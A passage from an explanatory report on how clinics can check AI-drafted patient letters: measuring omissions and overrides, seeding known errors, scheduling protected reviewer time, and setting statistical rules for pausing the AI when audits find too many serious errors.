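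Omissions are also common. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in AI-written notes. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a study of 100 AI summaries in which 25 omitted something relevant and only two contained invented content.

There is little evidence that people miss omissions more often than wrong statements. Fox and colleagues mention an experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught both at about the same rate. Starting with the draft and then checking it against the record probably disadvantages a reviewer who never met the patient more than one who did, because the first cannot check the letter from memory.

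The evidence is much clearer for AI reviewers. Fox and colleagues tested eight AI checker designs on pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. The checkers scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. Rewording the instructions did not help much. The checkers improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the better of two such methods still detected only 37% of the notes with an omission. A clinic should therefore not rely on an AI checker alone to find omissions. It could give its human reviewers a similar list of facts to look for, with allergies, changes in medicine and follow-up dates at the top.

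### What a short checking time can mean

If the clinic's average checking time falls from four minutes to two, the drafts may have improved, the reviewers may have learned where to look, or they may have stopped comparing the drafts with anything. We can't tell which from the average alone, and it can hide large differences between letters. For example, a reviewer who spends ten seconds on each of four letters and just over nine minutes on a fifth averages two minutes per letter.

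Some reviews are too short to check anything. In 2023 the American investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims whose procedure did not match the diagnosis, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna replied that the system helped it pay doctors faster for common, low-cost procedures, and that the review did not deny anyone care because it came after treatment. The software's rule may be sensible, but nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors' signatures did not show that anyone had checked its results.

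More activity does not prove that a reviewer is really checking. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes people who kept prompting an AI system and approving its actions without thinking about the content. They would look busy in a log of clicks and scrolling.

### Override records

An *override* is a reviewer's decision to change or reject an AI suggestion. Apart from false alarms and changes of style, the share of suggestions that reviewers override is

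override rate = share of drafts with an error × share of those errors found

In the invented clinic, the override rate is 18% × 5/6, or 15%. Now suppose the clinic's records show 3%. Perhaps only 3.6% of drafts contain an error and reviewers still find five in six, so 0.6 letters in every 100 go out with an error. Or perhaps 18% of drafts still contain an error and reviewers find only one in six, so 15 letters in every 100 go out with one. An override rate of 3% can therefore come from an excellent service or from one that hardly checks its drafts.

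A reviewer may accept a suggestion without believing it. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly with nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. Accepting a suggestion is often easier than overriding it. Toro-Tobon gives the example of a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule to be harmless when an AI tool flags it as probably cancerous. To override the tool, the specialist must document the reasons and reassure the patient, and may be liable if the tool turns out to be right.

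Override records are more useful for comparing reviewers who handle similar letters. A reviewer who changes 1% of drafts when colleagues change 15% may have easier letters or may not be reading the drafts. A manager can find out which by having someone recheck a few of them. If reviewers record the reason for each change, the manager can also tell corrected doses from changes in tone.

### Audits and seeded errors

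An audit can show whether few overrides mean few errors if the auditors examine the original drafts as well as the released letters. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe. Physicians rated 356 of the notes for errors such as omissions and invented content, and scored how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it. The vendor separately reported how much of the text the physicians had edited. Unlike the vendor's figure, the ratings show whether the text needed editing.

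Audits are slow to reveal a decline in the quality of checking. If the invented clinic audits six released letters a day, it should expect to find between three and four errors in 20 working days. If the rate of escaped errors doubled, it should expect about seven, but chance alone could easily produce a difference that large.

*Seeded errors*, which are known mistakes deliberately placed in a reviewer's work, give a more direct measure. Airports similarly add images of weapons to the X-ray images of passengers' bags. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that screeners learn immediately when they have spotted a fake, and get more training if their monthly score is too low.

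Seeding can also improve detection. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, students searched for two rare shapes among similar ones. Their detection of the real targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6% when the researchers mixed in known targets and gave feedback on them. In another experiment, a shape that never appeared among the known targets became no easier to find. A clinic that seeds only wrong doses may therefore make its reviewers better at finding wrong doses without learning how well they catch missing allergies. Epping and colleagues studied a commercial platform where people label medical images. Labelers missed fewer positives when half of the practice images were positive, instead of a fifth, even though positives remained just as rare in the real work.

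Good seeded errors are hard to make. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove a fact completely from a clinical note, 44% of their attempts failed, mostly because the fact remained in some form or the note no longer read naturally. The clinic must also make sure no seeded error reaches a patient, for instance by using copies of old letters that the system cannot send. It also needs a fair number of seeded errors. A reviewer who catches 17 of 20 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 62% to 97%, and checking those 20 letters takes 80 minutes.

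Together, the measures separate cases that look identical on a clock:

| What is happening | Overrides | Seeded errors caught | Errors in original drafts | Errors in released letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good drafts, careful checking | Few | Most | Few | Few |
| Flawed drafts, skilled reviewers | Many | Most | Many | Few |
| Flawed drafts, no real check | Few | Few | Many | Many |
| Good drafts, no real check | Few | Few | Few | Few |

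The easiest problem to overlook is a lack of real checking when the drafts are good, because the released letters are fine until a software update or a new kind of patient makes the drafts worse. Of these measures, only seeded errors can reveal the lack of checking before that happens.

### Whether review can be the main safeguard

Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, argue that people make mistakes and that a safety system should not depend on their watchfulness. Toro-Tobon raises the same objection to clinician review and adds that clinicians often cannot see how an AI system reached its output. AHRQ notes that hospitals often buy AI tools to lighten clinicians' mental work, but clinicians may get that benefit only by reviewing the output less carefully.

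The evidence on automation bias and rare errors supports this argument, but other studies show that reviewers can resist bad advice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists read lung samples with and without AI. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 observations met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians kept their correct answer in about 65% of the cases where the AI contradicted it with a wrong one.

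The design of the review can improve these results. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 physicians worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which contained serious errors in half the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case, based on three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9). The rating probably helps less when all the models make the same mistake. Errors were far more common than in most real services, so the trial does not show whether physicians would keep paying attention to the ratings after months in which nearly all were green.

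O'Kane and colleagues report a large fall in clinically significant errors after human review of speech-recognition notes, which is the strongest evidence for such review. Few other safeguards could remove so many errors, and a service that dropped review because reviewers are fallible would be much less safe. But 7.8% of notes still contained clinically significant errors after review, which is too many if review is the final safeguard. For errors that could seriously harm a patient, the clinic needs at least one safeguard that does not depend on anyone's attention, such as software that compares every dose with the prescribing record and is as reliable on the 120th letter as on the first.

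## Protected checking time in practice

Even if software compares every dose with the prescribing record, a person still has to check the rest of the letter. *Protected checking time* is paid, scheduled time for this work. Managers cannot use it for other duties or shorten it to meet output targets. The service also has to decide who is on duty, how many letters they get, and what they may do with a bad one, because telling reviewers to take the time they need is not enough to protect it.

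### What makes the time protected

Protecting checking time starts with putting named people and hours on the rota. If the invented clinic tells its clinicians to check letters between patients, they will have no time on a full day and will either check the letters in the evening, unpaid, or sign them unread. The law firm DLA Piper, writing about European rules on human oversight, warns that a person may be "in the loop" in a governance document but have limited time in the real workflow.

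Reviewers also need to be free of other duties during those hours. The staff member who spotted the false diabetes diagnosis in the London patient's record was distracted and saved the wrong version. Interruptions also use up time. If phone calls take half an hour from each of three four-hour slots, only 10.5 of the 12 hours remain, barely enough for the clinic's 10.4 hours of checking and repair.

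A fixed slot offers little protection if managers can keep adding letters to it. The clinic's letters take an average of 5.2 minutes each to check. A four-hour slot allows six minutes per letter for 40 letters, but only five for 48. Reviewers who are short of time may skim some cases, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, found signs of this when it looked at automated recruitment. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager who was trained to review every candidate's score but concentrated on those the software had marked green, and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as decisions made by the software alone.

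Output targets can lead reviewers to rush their checks even when enough hours are set aside. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, warns that reviewers may not have or take enough time if they must make a certain number of decisions a day. It cites research on social media moderators who typically had a few seconds for each post. A target for errors found would probably be no better, because reviewers could meet it by changing harmless wording.

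Without cover, one absence can disrupt the clinic for weeks. If one of the three reviewers is away, the other two have eight hours a day for 10.4 hours of work, and about 28 letters are left over each day. After five days the backlog is 12 hours of work. The full team has only 1.6 spare hours a day, so it then needs seven or eight working days to catch up.

Finally, reviewers need the authority to reject a draft or send it back. Fox Rothschild's *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025), a summary of a report by the EU's data protection supervisor, says that operators should be able to act independently without fear of repercussions. The Dutch Data Protection Authority gives an example from Polish job centres, where a handbook told staff that the system recorded every change they made. Staff feared punishment for errors and rarely overrode the algorithm.

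This is a problem because services need records of overrides to find out how good the drafts are. ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, tells organisations to log each override and the reason for it. The clinic could make the log less threatening by recording acceptances in the same detail and using the reasons to assess the AI. The Dutch Data Protection Authority similarly says that organisations should check the quality of reviewers' work but not punish a reviewer for making a mistake.

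Reviewers also need time to use their authority to reject a draft. Rewriting a rejected letter by hand takes 12 minutes, twice the time a reviewer with 40 letters has for each one. A reviewer who is running late therefore has a reason to accept a poor draft. The clinic could let reviewers return poor drafts to the clinician who saw the patient, and subtract those letters from the reviewer's count for the day. The ICO also wants reviewers to be independent and able to influence senior decisions, with reporting lines that reflect this. In the clinic, that probably means they should not report to the manager who promised the board a saving.

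### How many hours to schedule

The calculation starts with the measured checking and repair time per letter. In the invented clinic, this is 5.2 minutes, or 10.4 hours a day across all letters. Three reviewers with four hours each provide 12 hours, so utilisation is 87%.

If the clinic grows to 144 letters a day, checking them will take 12.5 hours, which is more time than the reviewers have. At their current pace, a backlog will grow by five or six letters a day and reach about 110 after 20 working days. But reviewers may prevent a backlog by spending 12 seconds less on each check. To get back to 87% utilisation, they would have to spend 52 seconds less. A manager who sees no backlog therefore can't assume that the team has enough time.

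A service should not base its checking time on how long reviewers take when they are already rushed, because the new rota would then leave them just as rushed. The Dutch Data Protection Authority recommends testing the system before it goes into use and finding out during those tests how much time assessors need. It suggests going through the process with them several times, using synthetic cases if necessary.

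The service also has to decide how thorough each check should be. In the earlier example where each missed error took 193 minutes to put right, the best checking time was six minutes rather than four. A six-minute check finds more errors, so repair time also rises slightly, and the clinic's load becomes 14.7 hours. Keeping utilisation at 87% would then take 17 hours of reviewer time a day. A rota with 12 hours in effect commits the clinic to four-minute checks, which miss more errors.

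Leave, sickness and training reduce the hours further. If each reviewer is away on 15% of working days, the 12 hours on the rota supply only 10.2 on average, less than the load. Adding a fourth reviewer with the same hours would bring the average to 13.6 hours and utilisation to 76%.

Some of the time may also go to work that keeps reviewers alert. The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests regularly having assessors make a decision without the algorithm. If each of the clinic's three reviewers wrote two of the day's letters by hand, the total work in their slots would rise from 10.4 hours to 11.1. This would help them stay in practice for a pause in the AI-assisted workflow, but it would use nearly half of the spare time.

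### Why letters wait before the hours run out

Delays build up well before utilisation reaches 100%. The simplest queue formula, known as M/M/1, describes one reviewer with one queue:

average wait = average time per letter × u ÷ (1 − u)

where u is utilisation. The term 1 − u is the share of the reviewer's time that is spare. Letters arrive unevenly, and a reviewer who has nothing to do at ten o'clock cannot save that time for eleven, when five letters arrive together. With little spare time, the reviewer takes a long time to clear such a cluster, and more letters are likely to arrive in the meantime.

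The table shows average waits in multiples of one check, including any repair. One check takes the clinic 5.2 minutes.

| Utilisation | Reviewer time needed for 10.4 hours of load | Wait with one reviewer per queue | Wait with three reviewers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14.9 hours | 2.3 checks (12 minutes) | 0.5 checks (3 minutes) |
| 87% | 12.0 hours | 6.5 checks (34 minutes) | 1.9 checks (10 minutes) |
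| 95% | 10.9 hours | 19 checks (99 minutes) | 6.0 checks (31 minutes) |

Cutting the rota from 12 hours to 10.9 saves about an hour of pay a day but roughly triples the time letters wait.

Sharing a queue shortens the wait because no reviewer is idle while another has letters waiting. But reviewers then check letters about patients they have never met, which makes omissions harder to spot. Sharing may also not be allowed, because NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes the person who used the scribe responsible for checking its notes. A clinic following that guidance would have a separate queue for each clinician, so letters would wait longer.

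The formula assumes that letters arrive at random around a steady average rate, and that the reviewer takes them in order and never speeds up. It also assumes that checking times follow an exponential distribution, with many short checks and a few very long ones, and that the queue has run long enough to settle. Real clinics depart from all of these assumptions. For example, if all 40 of a reviewer's letters are ready when the slot begins, a letter waits an average of 101 minutes while the reviewer checks those ahead of it. The formula is useful for showing how quickly delay grows as spare time shrinks, but the clinic should not use it to promise patients a delivery time.

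### Planning for slow letters

Two clinics with the same average checking time can have very different delays. For other patterns of checking time, the one-reviewer formula needs an extra factor:

(1 + v) ÷ 2

where v is the variance of the time per letter divided by the square of its mean. If every letter took exactly 5.2 minutes, v would be zero and the average wait at 87% utilisation would be about 17 minutes. Now suppose that nine letters in ten take three minutes and the tenth takes 25. The mean is still 5.2 minutes, but v is 1.6 and the average wait is 44 minutes.

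Slow letters also cause overruns. With this mix, the clinic expects 12 slow letters a day, and 17 or more will overfill its 12 hours of reviewer time. That happens on about 9% of days, even if exactly 120 letters arrive every day and nobody is absent. Another 36 minutes would cut this to about 3%.

The clinic can often tell from the patient's record which letters will be slow to check. In another example from NHS England, someone who understands the other language may need to confirm a scribe's translation of a consultation. A reviewer with a long list of medicines to compare should get fewer letters that day. If the caseload limit counts every letter equally, reviewers have a reason to leave the difficult ones for someone else. The clinic could instead count a slow letter as five or more ordinary ones.

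### Minimum times per item

Some services might prefer a simpler rule, where the software blocks approval until the document has been open for a set time. This would prevent sign-offs as fast as the Cigna doctors' and stop people from approving a whole batch with one click. A reviewer whose manager wants more letters could also cite the minimum time as a reason they can't do more.

Reading speed gives a rough basis for setting the checking time. At the speed Akhlaghi and colleagues assumed for clinicians, a clinician needs about 75 seconds to read a 300-word letter once, without comparing it with anything. An approval after 20 seconds is hard to defend unless the reviewer had already read the letter elsewhere.

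Staff can meet a minimum checking time without checking anything. They can open a letter and answer an email until the button becomes active, or open ten letters in separate windows and let all ten timers run together. Timing only the window in use can prevent some of this, but it cannot show whether the reviewer is comparing the letter with the record. The minimum can also become the normal time, particularly if reviewers see a countdown and assume it shows how long the organisation thinks a check should take.

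A high minimum can also reduce the time spent on difficult letters. Suppose half the clinic's letters need two minutes of checking and half need six. A minimum set at the four-minute average would add two minutes to each easy letter, raising the load from 10.4 hours to 12.4. That is more time than the reviewers have, so they would probably spend less than the required six minutes on the harder letters.

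A clinic would do better to set a low minimum time and use it to decide which approvals to audit. It could let a reviewer approve a letter after 40 seconds but have someone recheck a sample of these quick approvals. If the letters are simple and correct, the reviewer has done nothing wrong. The ICO suggests a more direct test, which it calls mystery shopping, where an organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information to see whether their input is meaningful. Like seeded errors, this tests whether reviewers notice a problem, which a timer can't measure.

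### What the guidance asks for

Official guidance generally tells organisations to give reviewers enough time but does not specify how much. In its audit toolkit, the ICO asks for a manageable caseload and enough resources for reviewers to give "appropriate time" to their tasks. NHS England tells clinicians to check an AI scribe's notes every time they use it, "within a timeframe that allows for a meaningful review". AHRQ advises American hospitals to train staff, monitor AI tools and set up ways to report incidents, but does not advise them to set aside time for checking.

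The Dutch Data Protection Authority states that the less time an assessor has, the less meaningful the human intervention will be. It gives no ideal time because this depends on the context. Instead it asks how long assessors usually have, how many cases they assess a day and whether there is a daily minimum. The authority issued its final guidelines in July 2025 after a public consultation, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

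Leaving out a number is reasonable, since a reviewer may need seconds for a scanned invoice and half an hour for a discharge summary. But it lets an organisation claim that it gives reviewers appropriate time without working out how much they have. The Dutch questions help because the answers can be checked against each other. A clinic with 120 letters and four hours of reviewer time a day has two minutes per letter, including repairs, so it cannot truthfully report four minutes per check.

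None of these documents reserves paid hours for checking. Reviewers who want that protection would have to get it from their employer, perhaps through a union agreement that specifies the hours and the caseload.

The State of Oregon's policy attachment of June 2026 covers what a reviewer should check. For low-risk internal work, the state lists names, dates, amounts, thresholds, policy references and any conclusions, and tells the reviewer to scan the output and verify the facts that would cause harm if they were wrong. Uses that the state flags as higher-risk need more detailed requirements and specific safeguards. The attachment gives no checking time for either, but such a list makes the time much easier to estimate, because a service can measure how long each item takes to verify.

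Before releasing a letter, the Oregon reviewer should be able to say honestly, "If this is wrong, it's on me". A reviewer with 90 seconds for a complicated letter cannot honestly say this and should be free to hold the letter back. The Dutch Data Protection Authority says responsibility should not lie with the assessor alone, which seems right when the organisation decides how many letters each person gets.

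EDPS (2026), a checklist from the EU's data protection supervisor, also matches oversight to risk, calling for more formal and robust oversight where processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk and accepting lighter approaches elsewhere. This supports giving more reviewer time to a letter that changes a patient's medicine than to one that confirms an appointment.

### When UK law requires meaningful involvement

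The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) treats a decision as fully automated when nobody played a meaningful part in making it, and a check that is too short can leave a decision in that category. Extra safeguards then apply if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone.

ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making, sets out what meaningful involvement requires. The person should:

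- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

The ICO expects reviewers to apply these criteria to every decision about a person, and organisations to record how the reviewer was involved. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no meaningful human involvement. This makes sampling and triage more complicated for these decisions than for other work. An organisation may still let software make some of these decisions alone, but it must apply the legal safeguards, and tighter restrictions cover decisions based on sensitive data such as health records.

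The criteria include no minimum time, although a reviewer cannot meet the last one in a few seconds if the file is long. Most clinic letters report what a clinician has already decided, so these rules probably do not cover them. The rules could cover an AI tool that decides who receives a treatment, because the ICO lists access to medical interventions as an example of a significant effect.

The guidance was a draft for consultation. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026) reports that the ICO planned to publish a final version in summer 2026, and that a statutory code, which courts must take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027.

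ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. Most employers in the ICO's recruitment work believed that people were meaningfully involved, but the evidence indicated that they were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. A figure for minutes spent checking each case would be more informative than either of these self-reports.

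### Whether protected time cancels the business case

A manager might object that paying people to check AI output removes the reason for buying the AI. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS urges sector to take advantage of AI scribes* (2026) reports that NHS England has promoted scribes partly on the grounds that they could save two to three minutes a consultation and free clinicians to see other patients. If that figure already allows for careful checking, a hospital can safely use the time for appointments. If it does not, a check of two to three minutes would use up the whole saving, and a hospital that had already booked the extra patients would have no time left for checking.

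Most of the cost exists whether or not anyone schedules it. Without protected time, clinicians pay it by working unpaid in the evening, or patients pay it when a shortened check misses an error. Putting the hours on the rota makes the cost visible to the people deciding whether to keep the tool. It does add one real expense, the spare time that keeps the queue short. Counting this spare time, the saving is

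saving per item = unaided time − instruction − (checking + average repair) ÷ planned utilisation

For the invented clinic, this gives a saving per letter of 12 − 1 − 5.2 ÷ 0.867, or 5.0 minutes, compared with 5.8 before. Across 120 letters, the clinic saves ten hours a day instead of 11.6. With the six-minute check, it still saves about five hours a day, and fewer errors reach patients. The formula slightly understates the time the AI saves, because clinicians who write letters unaided also need some spare time to keep letters from piling up.

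Other uses stop being worthwhile once checking time is scheduled. If a reply to a patient takes three minutes to write and 2.5 minutes to check, using an AI draft appeared to save half a minute. At 87% utilisation, each check needs 2.9 minutes of scheduled time, so the saving falls to about seven seconds, before subtracting the time spent instructing the AI and correcting the draft. The clinic should write those replies by hand, unless staff find the drafts less tiring and it is willing to accept the extra staff time.

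The objection is stronger for low-risk work, where fully protecting checking time could cost more than the errors it prevents. Checking the notes of an internal meeting, for example, does not require a rota or a caseload limit. The service could check only the few facts that matter, as the State of Oregon does, or openly accept a certain rate of errors. For work that can hurt someone, a tool that saves money only when reviewers skip part of the check has no sound business case, and the service should not expect to create one by adding patients or letters.

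Protected hours can also outlast the need for them. If a new model halves the number of drafts that need repair, the clinic's load falls by 1.2 hours a day, and it could reasonably return some of that time to appointments. Shorter checks are a weaker reason to cut protected hours, since reviewers may have stopped checking properly. The clinic should first confirm that reviewers still catch as many seeded errors as before.

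## Pausing when errors or breaches exceed a limit

Some errors will get past reviewers even when their time is protected, so a service has to decide in advance how many it will accept before pausing the AI arm. A few kinds of breach are serious enough to justify a pause the first time they happen. Most kinds of error also occur without AI, so the service should judge them by their rate.

### Breaches that halt the AI arm at once

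The invented clinic halts the AI arm immediately if a patient is seriously harmed after an error in a letter, if private information goes to the wrong person, or if a letter goes out without review.

Release without review is the clearest case for pausing because the acceptable number is zero. One unreviewed letter means that a control has failed, and staff have to check how many others went out the same way. A privacy disclosure can also happen again while the fault that caused it remains. The Ontario transcription tool that sent meeting notes to former staff, for example, could have done so again after the next meeting.

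A single grave harm is weaker evidence against the AI, since people also cause grave harm when they write letters by hand. If one letter in 20,000 led to grave harm however the clinic wrote it, an AI arm sending 600 letters a week would halt about every 33 weeks without being any more dangerous than the comparison arm. The clinic should still halt, because another patient could be hurt while someone works out whether the AI was responsible. But it should use the halt to investigate, without assuming that the AI was at fault.

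The list of breaches that trigger an immediate halt needs to be short and precise. If "privacy disclosure" includes every letter posted to an old address, the AI arm will halt for mistakes that the comparison arm makes just as often, and staff may start describing incidents in ways that avoid the rule. The clinic could restrict the term to disclosures where the AI system supplied the content or the recipient, and halt whenever it is unclear whether the system did so.

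### Writing a limit on a rate

A rule like "pause if there are too many serious errors" leaves the decision to whoever reads the audit. The invented clinic's rule is more specific:

| Part of the rule | The invented clinic's choice |
|---|---|
| Numerator | Released letters with at least one serious error, meaning one that could change a patient's treatment or follow-up |
| Denominator | 50 letters drawn at random from those the AI arm released that week |
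| Time window | Monday to Friday by date of release, with the audit finished by the following Wednesday |
| Comparison arm | A few letters a week that staff still write by hand, audited in the same way |
| Who classifies errors | Two clinicians who did not review the letters and do not know which arm they came from |
| Limit | Pause when the audit finds a third letter with a serious error |

Small departures from these terms can make the rule much weaker. If the true rate of serious errors is 5%, a full audit of 50 letters has a 46% chance of finding at least three. If the auditors check only 30 letters, the chance falls to 19%, so the clinic should audit all 50 before it counts the week as passed. If they check all 50 but the classifiers call half of the serious errors minor, the chance falls to 13%, which is a good reason not to let the manager who promised the saving decide which errors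 are serious.

The comparison arm is more useful for setting the limit than for judging a single week. Suppose auditors checked 50 letters from each arm in one week and found three serious errors, all in the AI arm. If both arms were equally accurate, all three would still be in the AI arm about 12% of the time. Over several months, though, the handwritten letters show how often the clinic made serious errors before it used AI. If that rate were 2%, a limit of three errors in 50 letters would probably pause the AI arm at least once every half-year, even if it were no worse than the staff.

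### How often the rule is wrong

If a share p of released letters contain a serious error, the chance that an audit of 50 finds at least three is

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰ − 50p(1 − p)⁴⁹ − 1,225p²(1 − p)⁴⁸

The three subtracted terms are the chances of finding none, one and two. Suppose the clinic is willing to accept a rate of 1%, which would mean a third of its escaped errors are serious. At that rate, the rule causes a false pause in 1.4% of weeks. Over 26 weeks, the chance of at least one false pause is 1 − 0.986²⁶, or about 30%.

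The clinic can change the size of the audit, the limit or both:

| Letters audited each week | Pause at | False pause in a given week (true rate 1%) | At least one false pause in 26 weeks | Caught in a given week (true rate 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 1.4% | 30% | 46% |
| 50 | 4 | 0.2% | 4% | 24% |
| 100 | 3 | 7.9% | 88% | 88% |
| 100 | 4 | 1.8% | 38% | 74% |
| 100 | 5 | 0.3% | 9% | 56% |

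Raising the limit to four in 50 without enlarging the audit makes false pauses rare, but the clinic then takes an average of 4.2 weeks to catch a 5% error rate instead of 2.2. Doubling the audit without changing the limit catches that error rate sooner but causes more false pauses. Only a larger audit with a higher limit improves both figures, as in the last row, and this takes another eight hours of auditing a week at ten minutes a letter.

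A weekly count also leaves out errors from earlier weeks. If auditors found two serious errors every week for ten weeks, the rule would never pause the AI arm, although 20 errors in 500 letters is four times the accepted rate. The clinic could add a limit on the total over several weeks, or use a cumulative-sum chart, which adds up small excesses as they occur.

### Adjusting the limit for repeated looks

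The 30% chance of a false pause arises because anyone who checks results often enough will eventually see a bad run by chance. To keep that risk to 5% over 26 weeks, the clinic would need a limit that gives a false pause in only 0.2% of weeks, which in practice means four errors in 50.

Clinical trials have the same problem in a milder form, because each look at the results includes all the earlier data. *Bayes factor benefits for clinical psychology* puts the chance of a false alarm at 5% for one test at the standard 5% level and 25% for 20 looks at accumulating data. Twenty tests on entirely separate data would have a 64% chance of at least one.

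A *group-sequential* design fixes the number of looks in advance and divides the allowed chance of a false alarm among them. At each look, the statistician calculates a z-score, which is the difference between the arms divided by its standard error, and stops the trial if the score passes a boundary. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) describes the two best-known boundaries. Pocock proposed the same boundary at every look. O'Brien and Fleming proposed one that starts high and comes down, with the boundary at look j out of K equal to

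c × √(K ÷ j)

where c is a constant chosen to keep the overall false-alarm rate at the agreed level. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* adds a third, the Haybittle–Peto boundary, which is very strict until the last look and then close to the ordinary one. For five equally spaced looks and an overall rate of 5%, the boundaries are roughly:

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto |
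|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 2.04 | 1.96 |

A single test would need a z-value of only 1.96. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary makes it almost impossible to stop at the first look but barely raises the threshold at the last one, which suits a trial designed to show a benefit. Pocock's boundary is often better for detecting harm, because it allows a trial to stop while few people have been exposed.

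The choice of boundary can determine whether a trial stops. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* reanalysed a trial in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, as if it had used each type of boundary to decide whether the new treatment was worth pursuing. At the second look, the trial would have continued under the O'Brien–Fleming boundary and stopped under the Pocock boundary. The estimated effects were nearly the same, although the two versions used slightly different amounts of data.

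These designs are for trials with a final look at the data, such as a pilot. A permanent service has no final look, so no weekly limit can keep the chance of a false pause below 5% forever. The clinic could treat each half-year as a separate trial, but it might find it easier to choose a limit by the average time between false pauses, which is about 72 weeks for a limit of three errors in 50.

### Bayesian rules

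A Bayesian rule pauses the work when the results so far make it probable enough that the true rate is above a limit. The calculation starts with a *prior*, which describes the rates that seemed plausible before anyone had results. For events that either happen or don't, the prior usually has two numbers, a and b. *Toxicity Monitoring Rule for a Two-Cohort Phase II Clinical Trial* (2026) explains that these work like a imaginary patients who had the event and b who did not. After k events among n real patients, the average estimate of the rate is

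(a + k) ÷ (a + b + n)

and the full spread of plausible rates is a beta distribution with parameters a + k and b + n − k. The trial stops if the part of this distribution above the limit reaches a threshold.

*PIONEER-Panc*, a trial of several treatments for pancreatic cancer, has a published rule of this kind for treatments that need safety monitoring. Its prior has a = 0.6 and b = 1.4, so it counts for only two patients and has an average rate of 30%. The researchers will end a treatment arm early if there is more than an 80% probability that over 30% of patients suffer severe side effects. They translated this into counts that anyone can apply: stop at five patients out of the first ten, eight out of 20 or 12 out of 30. They also worked out how the rule would perform:

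| True rate of severe side effects | Chance of stopping early | Average number of patients treated |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 29.2 |
| 30% | 27% | 25.8 |
| 40% | 62% | 20.1 |
| 50% | 88% | 14.9 |
| 60% | 98% | 11.8 |

If the true rate were 40%, well above the limit, the rule would fail to stop the treatment more than a third of the time. With 30 patients, it could stop unsafe treatments more often only by also stopping more safe ones.

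According to *Practical Bayesian Guidelines for Small Randomized Oncology Trials*, researchers usually choose a threshold between 80% and 95% and adjust it by simulation until the rule rarely stops a safe treatment and usually stops a dangerous one. *Evidence-to-Decision (E2D)* (2026) arrived at 65.5% this way, which means stopping when five of the first 12 patients have unacceptable side effects. The chance of stopping is 7% if the true rate of these side effects is 20%, and 56% if it is 40%. Stopping at four patients would catch more dangerous treatments, but it would exceed the design's 10% limit on false stops.

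A Bayesian rule for the invented clinic might pause the AI arm if there is at least an 80% probability that more than 2% of letters contain a serious error. If earlier audits suggested a rate of about 1%, the clinic could use a prior equivalent to one bad letter and 99 good ones. Two serious errors in the first week's audit of 50 letters would then give a 43% probability that the rate is above 2%. If auditors kept finding two a week, the probability would rise to 63%, 77% and then 85%, and the clinic would pause in the fourth week, even though the weekly count had never reached its limit.

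The prior matters a great deal when errors are rare. With this prior, the clinic pauses after four serious errors in the first 50 letters. With the "uninformative" prior of one bad letter and one good one, which many trials use, it pauses after two, because that prior starts from a guess that 50% of letters contain errors. A prior that is too favourable is more dangerous because it can hide a problem for weeks. Walløe, Hjort and Thoresen (2019), in *Why results from Bayesian statistical analyses of clinical trials*, warn that strong priors can mislead when there are few observations. A clinic should therefore not base its prior on the supplier's marketing material.

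A long run of good results can also make the Bayesian rule react far too slowly if a software update makes the drafts much worse. After 20 weeks at a 1% error rate, the clinic would have audited 1,000 letters, and even six serious errors in the next 50 would leave the probability under 10%. The calculation should restart after every update, as a count of clean audits should, and the clinic should keep the weekly count alongside it.

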